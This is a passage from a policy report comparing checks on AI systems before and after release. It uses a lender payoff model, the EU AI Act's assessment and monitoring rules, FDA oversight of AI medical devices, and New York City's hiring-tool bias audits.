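| Inputs and design | A firm shows, to get a licence, that it will not use banned data | A conformity assessment confirms that it has not used them | Investigators look for banned data after harm has occurred |
| The trained model | Not possible | The firm documents and reports how the model weighs its inputs | Investigators ask whether faulty training caused a disparity |
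| Outcomes | Not possible | Not possible | An analyst measures the model's effect on different groups |

Prior certification takes place before release and periodic audits after it, but both can enforce the same rule about a trained model. Gillis and colleagues consider such rules the main opportunity that algorithms offer regulators. A lending model is a mathematical function that an auditor can run on test cases, whereas nobody can fully describe a loan officer's judgement before the officer starts work. A rule about the model also applies to something the firm controls, unlike the number of defaults, which depends partly on the economy.

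Under American discrimination law, a model's outcomes can already prompt a later review of the model itself. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the disparity can lead to a court case. The court then considers whether the employer had a business justification for the tool, which depends on what its makers designed it to predict.

### The lender example

Gillis and colleagues illustrate the options with a lender that chooses among three rules for granting credit. Under the risky rule, the lender gives credit to many people, and under the conservative rule, only to very safe borrowers. The imprecise rule adds useless noise, and neither the lender nor the regulator wants it. The economy after release may be stable or unstable. The table gives the lender's profit and the regulator's utility, which measures how well the result serves the regulator's aims.

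| Lending rule | Lender's profit: stable / unstable | Regulator's utility: stable / unstable | Visible outcome: stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | bad / bad |

Before choosing, the lender learns from its training data how likely the economy is to be stable. With probability 1/4, the data show that the economy will certainly be unstable. Otherwise, they show a 2/3 chance that it will be stable. Overall, the economy is equally likely to be stable or unstable.

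After encouraging data, the risky rule gives the regulator an expected utility of 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−1) = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative rule. After a warning that is certain to be right, the risky rule gives −1 and the conservative rule still gives 2. The regulator therefore wants the lender to use the risky rule only when the data are encouraging. But the lender always prefers the risky rule, because it earns the lender more in both kinds of economy.

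If the regulator does nothing, the lender always uses the risky rule, and the regulator's utility is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × (−1) = 2. A fixed ban on the risky rule also gives 2, because the lender then uses the conservative rule even when the risk would be worthwhile.

Suppose the regulator instead punishes every bad outcome by reducing the lender's profit to −6. After encouraging data, the risky rule earns the lender an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−6) = 2, and the conservative rule earns 3. The lender therefore always uses the conservative rule, and the regulator's utility is again 2.

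Auditing the model before release lets the regulator permit the risky rule after encouraging data and forbid it after a warning. The audit reduces the regulator's utility by c, so the expected utility is 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2 − c = 2.75 − c.

The regulator can also run this audit only after a risky rule has produced a bad outcome, and punish the lender only if it ignored a warning. That threat makes the lender follow the data, so bad outcomes occur only when encouraging data turn out to be wrong, which has a probability of 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The average cost of auditing therefore falls to c/4.

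| Regime | Lender's choice | Lender's profit | Regulator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 4 | 2 |
| Fixed ban on the risky rule | Always conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Profit of −6 after any bad outcome | Always conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Model audit before release | Follows the data | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Model audit only after a bad outcome | Follows the data | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

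The audit before release beats the options without an audit only if c is below 0.75, while the late audit remains worthwhile until c reaches 3.

The poor result from punishing outcomes depends on the size of the penalty. If a bad outcome reduced the lender's profit to 0 instead of −6, the lender would still take the risk after encouraging data, for an expected profit of 4, and would play safe after a warning. The regulator would get 2.75 without paying for an audit. With these payoffs, any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 has this effect. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty can work, but say it may fail if a stable economy is still possible after a warning. The regulator would also have to know the lender's profits fairly well to choose the right penalty. With a late audit, it can know them less precisely, because even a harsh penalty falls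 only on lenders that ignored their data.

### When nobody notices the harm

Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator always sees a bad outcome. An extension that is not in their chapter drops this assumption. Suppose that someone notices a bad outcome, and the regulator acts on it, only with probability p. A lender that has received a warning and still uses the risky rule keeps its profit of 2 if the harm goes unnoticed and ends up with −6 if it does not. Its expected profit is

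2 × (1 − p) − 6 × p = 2 − 8p

The conservative rule would earn the lender 1, so the threat of a late audit works only if p is greater than 1/8. If the harshest available penalty leaves the lender with a profit of 0, the expected profit from ignoring the warning is 2 × (1 − p), so p has to be greater than 1/2 and the regulator needs to catch harm four times as often. The audit before release does not depend on p, but with a late audit, if p is below the threshold, the lender always takes the risk and the regulator's utility falls back to 2, minus the cost of any audits.

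Complaints from affected people can raise p. Suppose that each harmed borrower independently has a 1% chance of complaining, and that one complaint is enough to start an audit. With 14 harmed borrowers, the chance of at least one complaint is 13%, just above 1/8. It takes 69 borrowers to raise that chance to 1/2. In practice, people in the same position often stay silent for the same reason, such as not knowing that a model made the decision. A right to be told about a system therefore makes late checking more effective, and so does an authority that follows up on complaints.

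Regular outcome audits also raise p. An audit with 80% power would put p above both thresholds even if nobody complained, provided it measured the right harm. Pymetrics's pooled analysis of live results did not measure the right harm.

### Other weaknesses of late checking

The threat of punishment barely deters a firm that has little to lose. In the example, if the regulator can't reduce the lender's profit below 1, the lender will ignore warnings even when the harm is always discovered.

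The regulator must also carry out the audits it promised. When lenders comply, every audit after release clears the lender, because the bad outcome was bad luck. A regulator that is short of money will be tempted to stop paying for audits that never find anything. If lenders expect this, they'll return to the risky rule. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits in advance, and they leave weaker commitment for later work.

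Audits after release also depend on records. Shavell notes that an accident can destroy the evidence of whether someone took precautions. An AI provider can lose such evidence more easily, by overwriting the version of the model that made the decisions or discarding the training data.

Even with good records, a modern model may be too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator has to audit it using a simplified description. Gillis and colleagues point out that a description is useless if it makes the risky and conservative rules look alike, however accurate it is otherwise. The description needs to preserve the differences on which the firm and the regulator disagree. One approach is to run the model on selected cases that represent a bad scenario. They compare this to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. The model's complexity is just as much of a problem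 for audits before release.

The late audit in the example judges the lender only by what its data showed during training. A lender that chose well and then ignored a change in its market would pass. A periodic audit of a system that may drift therefore needs a further rule requiring the firm to keep watching for changes and respond to them.

The lender in the example gets its warning from its data without extra work, but other firms may have to investigate whether their products are harmful, and they may prefer not to find out. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divert resources from developing a product to discover whether it is harmful, and a regulator that can act only once the product is on the market. The paper first works out which fines, bans and investigation budgets would lead the regulator to make efficient decisions.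 Under those arrangements, the firm never investigates. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm would only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, but the fine for a known harm takes the whole profit, so the firm gains nothing by avoiding the ban.

To make the firm investigate, the government has to accept some worse decisions by the regulator, for example by allowing bans without proof even when the expected harm is small. The model covers products that a firm can't easily modify, such as asbestos. A provider that can retrain its system has more to gain from an early warning, so the result may be weaker for AI. It still suggests that in a late audit, the auditor should check whether the firm looked for problems as well as whether it ignored any, because otherwise the firm is safest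 if it doesn't look.

### The case for approval before release

Checking an AI system after release does little about harm that can't be undone. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) mention physical injury and election interference, since voters can't recast their votes. They add that some harms, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a faked video in the last days of a campaign, can happen too fast for any authority to respond.

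The choice depends partly on how severe the bad result is. Suppose the risky rule in the lender example gave the regulator −10 instead of −1 when the economy is unstable, a change that Gillis and colleagues do not make. After encouraging data, its expected utility would be 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−10) = 0, which is worse than the 2 from the conservative rule. The regulator would then prefer the conservative rule whether or not the data were encouraging, so a fixed ban on the risky rule would be the best policy, giving 2 without an audit. With the other payoffs unchanged, the ban is best whenever the bad result is worse than −4.

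Gillis and colleagues see a similar logic in arguments for restricting AI because it might threaten human existence. People who make these arguments tend to believe that nobody can predict what training will produce, that developers' aims conflict severely with society's, or that society would lose little by using simpler models.

Catastrophic harm also exceeds what most firms can pay. A company with assets of $10 million can lose only that amount whether its system causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. An authority that can refuse approval does not need to collect the $10 billion or wait for a victim who is willing and able to sue. Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers and their customers bear the cost of rules made in advance, while the cost of late remedies falls first on the victims. Victims may never recover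 their losses if they cannot afford a lawyer, or if they belong to a large group whose members each lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

Approval can also give firms legal certainty. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study a firm that does not know how much care a court will demand after an accident. If the firm expects to be liable in only 60% of cases, it counts only 60% of the harm that extra care would prevent, and may take too little care. But extra care also improves its chances in court, which may lead it to take too much. They say this uncertainty is large for new technologies, such as genetic engineering at the time. A safety standard set in advance can correct both errors.

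Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts discourage firms from entering a market or developing something new. Society may therefore gain by assessing risks beforehand and setting standards. A regulator may even have reason to promise not to reopen an approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should make that promise for activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only after they begin.

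### Replies to the case for approval

The catastrophe argument for checking before release is strongest for systems that could do sudden, severe and permanent damage. A biased lending or hiring model usually harms people one decision at a time, which leaves an authority time to intervene, although a person who has lost a job or a home may not get it back. Requiring approval for every such model means paying for a full audit each time, including for the many models that would never have caused harm.

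Approval also requires someone to predict the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this is hard for general-purpose systems with many uses, and that rules based on poor predictions may be too broad. They argue that responding to actual harm lets society learn and adjust its policy, though they concede that this is little comfort to the people harmed in the meantime. They expect an effective regime to need both approaches.

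The threat of damages is weaker against a firm that can't pay them, but an order to stop using a harmful system can still be effective. Such an order doesn't compensate anyone, and it comes too late if the harm is instant.

Economists disagree about how far approval should protect a firm from later claims. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that the law should rule out liability for activities that greatly benefit others, because the threat of lawsuits would discourage those activities. Shavell holds that complying with regulation should not shield a firm from negligence claims, because it would cost regulators too much to examine as many aspects of the firm's behaviour as a court does. The hiring case supports Shavell's position, since disparities arose even though pymetrics followed its testing procedure.

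Using both kinds of check changes how strict each should be. Kolstad and colleagues find that a safety standard should be lower when liability backs it up than when it stands alone, because the threat of lawsuits already encourages some care. Loseto and colleagues similarly conclude that governments that require authorisation should grant it leniently. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) objects that an audit produces a report but does not determine whether a system may run, and proposes certificates that an authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident or drift. This proposal is untested. The EU's AI Act already combines checks before and after release, though in a different form.

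### Rules that miss the harm

Checks before and after release can both fail because they regulate the wrong thing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call this regulatory mismatch in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Their main example is a proposal to license large language models to prevent biological weapons. They doubted that the models of the time added much to what people could find online. That judgement is less secure now that models are more capable, but they also argue that a licence for language models would not cover smaller, specialised models that can design toxic chemicals, or control the laboratories and raw materials that a weapon requires. Controls on laboratories and suppliers might prevent more harm.

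Licensing has other drawbacks. Officials would struggle to write one standard for a model with thousands of uses, and the cost of compliance could protect large companies from new competitors.

Audits can also miss the problems they are meant to find. Auditors need agreed criteria, but Guha and colleagues point out that fairness has several technical definitions, which can conflict. A system may meet the definition the auditor tests but not the one that matters to the people affected. Privacy can also conflict with fairness, since an auditor without data on applicants' race cannot easily measure racial disparities. When Guha and colleagues wrote, no American agency was positioned or resourced to conduct AI audits, and they considered it notoriously hard to ensure that private auditors are independent. Among other measures, they recommend that governments collect reports of adverse events,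 so that regulators can learn which harms are occurring before deciding what to license or audit.

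## How do existing approval schemes keep watch after approval?

The EU's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices both combine approval before sale with duties that continue afterwards. The company that makes a system does most of the later checking, and the authorities depend heavily on its reports. The AI Act covers many more kinds of system, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. The American rules are decades old, so there are recalls to examine.

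### A hiring filter under the AI Act

Suppose a company starts selling a game-based hiring filter like pymetrics's in the EU in 2028. Recruitment is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with credit scoring, welfare benefits and biometric identification, so the provider needs a conformity assessment before sale. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers do this assessment themselves for every use on the list except biometrics.

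*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, as reproduced by Springlex, divides the assessment into three parts. The provider checks that its quality management system (its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the filter satisfies the rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which has no expiry date, and can start selling the filter.

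The Commission could make this stricter without a new Act. Article 43 allows it to extend the outside assessment used for biometrics, or parts of it, to the other listed uses. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough qualified assessors exist. The Commission could use this power to introduce some of the compulsory outside audits that the Weizenbaum Institute's paper recommends.

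The filter needs a new assessment if the provider makes a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the games with video interviews would probably qualify. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes the provider described in the original documentation do not count.

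Drift does not count as a substantial modification either, because nobody has modified the system. Under this rule, Kopanitsa's four declining hospital systems would not have needed a new assessment. An unannounced update from an upstream supplier might count, but the provider would have to notice it first.

### When an outside body is involved

The provider of a biometric system can do its own assessment only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has designated. The provider normally chooses which one.

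Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate. According to the Commission's summary of *Article 44*, certificates last up to four years for systems on the Annex III list and up to five years for AI in regulated products, and can be extended. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

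While the certificate is valid, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body also carries out "periodic audits", but Annex VII sets no frequency for them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an audit at least every 12 months and an unannounced one at least every five years.

The audits in Annex VII are mainly process audits. The notified body checks that the provider still follows its approved procedures. It may also retest the system but does not have to. Pymetrics could easily have passed an audit like this despite the disparities among its real applicants.

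*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, extended these periodic audits to AI in products such as medical devices. Previously, only the Annex VII rules on access, testing and refusals applied to those products. Manufacturers allowed to certify a product themselves by applying harmonised standards can still do so, as long as the standards or common specifications they use also cover the AI requirements.

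### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 on post-market monitoring, reproduced in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to the self-assessed hiring filter after release. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data from deployers or other sources on the filter's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to evaluate whether it still complies. Because the data cover performance in actual use, this monitoring could catch drift.

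But the provider largely decides what to measure. A monitoring plan that relies on pooled figures, as pymetrics's analysis of live results does, might formally satisfy Article 72.

A binding template could have prevented this by specifying which results providers must report separately. The original Act required the Commission to adopt one by 2 February 2026, including a list of required elements. The 2026 Regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The official reason is that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisations. That is reasonable for a law that covers both exam-marking software and medical scanners, but a common minimum could have left room for that flexibility. The duties to monitor and to include the monitoring plan in the technical documentation remain in force.

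### Incident reports and orders to withdraw

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring filter could count.

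The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did. *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, by The Art of Service, lists the deadlines: 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A hospital will usually notice a death, but a disparity in hiring may become visible only when somebody compares selection rates job by job. Until then, the provider can truthfully say that it is unaware of any incident.

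The European Commission's text of *Article 73* gives the authority seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. These can include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Commission's draft guidance also forbids the provider, during its investigation, to alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis unless it informs the authorities.

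An authority can act without an incident report. Under Article 79, if it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A recall can mean disabling a system that customers are already using. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, which could include a filter that had passed all its tests.

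The AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds these powers for some systems, including AI systems built into very large online platforms and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 Regulation allows the Office to inspect premises, order access to a system, appoint outside auditors and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. The Office can close a case without finding a breach if the company offers binding commitments, and reopen it if the company breaks them.

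### What affected people receive

A rejected applicant can complain to the authority under Article 85, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 85*, and so can any other person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance. The article does not give the complainant a right to an investigation or set a deadline for an answer. By contrast, when a national authority refers a case to the AI Office, the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act.

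Complainants also have to find the right authority. A job applicant rejected by a filter that the employer bought from a specialist company would go to a national authority. If the filter was part of LinkedIn, a complaint about its provider would go to the AI Office, because PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists LinkedIn among the platforms the Office covers. The Office's online form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, requires a name, contact details and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. A rejected applicant may not know which company built the filter, let alone which rule it broke. The Office offers a separate anonymous channel only to people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

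Article 86 partly addresses this. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* confirms that the right covers only Annex III systems, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device does not gain it merely because the device is high-risk.

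Neither article entitles anyone to a new decision, compensation, access to the provider's monitoring results, or a pause in the system's use while the authority considers a complaint. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded*, calls the Act's rights limited compared with those in laws such as the GDPR. The legislators say in *Recital 170* (European Commission text) that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm.

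Article 110 of the AI Act provides for collective action by adding the Act to the EU's directive on representative actions. Under that directive, approved organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or order redress on behalf of a group of consumers. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026. The Weizenbaum paper instead names Article 77 as the basis for collective action, but that article allows public authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to obtain documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority.

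This is the closest the Act comes to letting affected people's representatives have a system stopped. However, the directive only protects consumers against traders. A borrower refused by a bank is clearly covered, but a job applicant may not count as a consumer, and a welfare agency is unlikely to count as a trader. The organisation can also sue only over an infringement, and the main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

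### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 Regulation postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have made the rules start once technical standards were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a limit. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed. According to the final Regulation, standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The lack of standards is a serious problem in a scheme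 based on self-assessment, because a provider without them has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate.

Opponents feared that people would go unprotected in the meantime. In November 2025, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions condemned the wider package of changes to the EU's digital laws as a rollback of rights. The EU's data-protection authorities supported simplification in their joint opinion of January 2026, but were concerned about the delay and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

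The delay also has a lasting effect because of Article 111. A provider that has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer's hiring filter has no such deadline. Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of systems that may never need a conformity assessment or post-market monitoring under the Act.

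The exemption rests on the assumption that an unchanged design carries no new risk, but Kopanitsa found the opposite. The exemption also gives a provider a reason to leave a flawed system alone, since a major repair would bring the system under the full rules. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a company like pymetrics, which trained a separate model for each job, because each new model might count as a new system or as another unit of the old one.

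It is also uncertain how the delay affects monitoring and incident reports. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Articles 72 and 73, which govern monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert concludes in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* that both articles have applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 defines high-risk systems, and Section 2 sets the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Until those sections apply, it is hard to say what a provider would have to monitor. The same difficulty affects the right to an explanation, which is also in Chapter IX.

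### AI medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. To get it, the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, usually without a clinical trial. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, while the riskiest devices need full approval based on stronger evidence.

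A manufacturer needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hardware better than models that developers retrain often. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a fracture detector for a new brand of scanner, provided the model still finds at least 95% of fractures in a set of test images. If it does, the manufacturer can release the retrained model without another submission.

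The plan resembles the AI Act's exception for changes described in advance, and neither addresses drift in a model that nobody has changed.

The FDA learns about problems mainly through adverse event reports. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a substantial risk to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

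This works best when the harm is sudden and its cause is visible. If a model misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and the doctor may blame a difficult scan rather than the software. A single missed tumour also does not show that the model has become less accurate.

### What the recalls show

After discovering a fault, a manufacturer usually starts a recall voluntarily. The FDA can order one if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A recalled device may stay in use if the manufacturer can correct the fault with a software update.

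*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The study found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

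Such early recalls suggest that many of the faults were present at release and that better testing might have found them. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation. That supports stricter checks before release as much as it supports later audits. However, the recalls look early partly because the study could not follow newer devices for long. A device authorised in 2023, for example, had not reached its third year when the data ended. The study also counts any recall of a device that contains AI, whether or not the AI was at fault.

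Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possible reason is that large companies have more devices in use, so more people have a chance to discover a fault. The other 890 devices had no recalls, but some may have caused errors that nobody traced to them.

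The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better information about how AI devices perform in use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to include performance monitoring plans in their applications. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure this performance, including which measures and data sources hospitals and manufacturers used, what should trigger a closer look, and how they responded when performance declined. The request did not impose any new duty. At that time, no general rule required manufacturers of most cleared devices to measure accuracy on real patients at regular intervals.

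The AI Act is stricter about monitoring after approval than the American scheme, since Article 72 will require continuous monitoring of every high-risk system that falls under the Act's full rules. The American scheme is stronger before sale because the FDA itself reviews a device, whereas nobody outside the company has to review a hiring filter in the EU. Neither scheme covers every system. Epic, for example, sold its original sepsis model without FDA clearance, and outside researchers exposed its weakness.

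### Who has to notice first

The two schemes respond differently to the same fault, but both need someone to detect it.

| Fault | AI Act, once its duties apply | American device rules | Who has to notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider makes a major unplanned change | New conformity assessment | New FDA submission | The provider |
| A supplier silently changes an underlying model | Possibly a new assessment | Possibly a new submission | The provider |
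| Inputs drift while the model stays the same | Post-market monitoring | Complaints, or a report if it could cause serious harm | The provider or deployer |
| One group receives worse results | Monitoring, if it separates the groups | Complaints, or a report if it could cause serious harm | Whoever compares the groups |
| The system contributes to a death | Report within 10 days | Report generally within 30 days | The deployer, often a hospital |

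The provider is a weak choice to monitor a system after approval because it may prefer not to investigate, as Figueroa and colleagues' model suggests. The deployer often has better data, because a hospital knows which patients fell ill and an employer knows whom it hired. The AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems and inform the provider and the authority when they see a risk. But an employer does not learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, and may have little reason to look for evidence that its own hiring was discriminatory.

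An equality body has more reason to check. Under Article 77, it could request the provider's monitoring records, which might show results for each job. But it needs grounds to suspect that particular system, and a rejected applicant's complaint may be the only grounds it gets.

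## What happened where yearly audits became law?

A compulsory yearly audit should find some faults that nobody has complained about, because the auditor has to look anyway. New York City began enforcing such a rule for automated hiring tools in July 2023, and the EU began applying one to the largest online platforms and search engines that August. New York's law produced few audits, many of them weak, and the city hardly enforced it. The EU's law is better drafted, but in its best-known case the regulator had identified the breaches before any platform published an audit.

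### New York's bias audit

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers jobs based at least partly at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to such an office.

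The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. If a tool selects 36 of 200 applicants from one group (18%) and 60 of 200 from another (30%), the first group's impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) takes these categories from the reports that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The categories don't include age or disability, so these audits could not test the age-discrimination claims against Workday.

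Many tools give applicants a score and let the employer choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a gap near the top of the scale. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43.

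The law sets no passing score. A ratio of 0.60 is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

This arrangement gives employers a reason not to publish. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC build a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal rule protects an employer that discloses one. The penalty for breaking the audit law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

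The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice states which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and explains how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as for a disability. A general statement on the company's careers page is enough for job applicants. The employer does not have to offer everyone a human review, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have no option but to apply elsewhere.

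### How many employers published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or might have completed an audit and withheld it to reduce its legal risk. It might also have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply, "null compliance".

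The difficulty comes largely from the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two employers used the same software to rank applicants in the same way, one could avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters gave more weight to experience. Applicants cannot see how an employer weighs these criteria, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge what the employer claims.

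A longer search found more audits, but still not many. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched periodically over 18 months, spending hundreds of hours. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some software vendors. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

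### What the audits contained

Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In the earlier study, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but its 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so the remaining 4% still averages roughly one low ratio per report. Neither set of audits represents hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results had the most reason to keep them private.

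Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. Audits are supposed to use "historical data" from the tool's actual use, and 75% of the reports did. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 9% did not make clear which they used. The city set no requirements for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. In another, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so every group would get the same scores on average no matter how the hiring tool worked.

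Historical data could also come mostly from other companies. The city's guidance lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, provided the employer contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling of this kind hid the disparities among pymetrics's applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably share some underlying results. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit reflected the employer that published it.

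Missing information about race and sex caused more trouble, and it affected 83% of the audits. Applicants may decline to give these details, and the city forbids auditors to infer them. The auditor leaves such people out of the ratios and reports how many there were. To show how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have:

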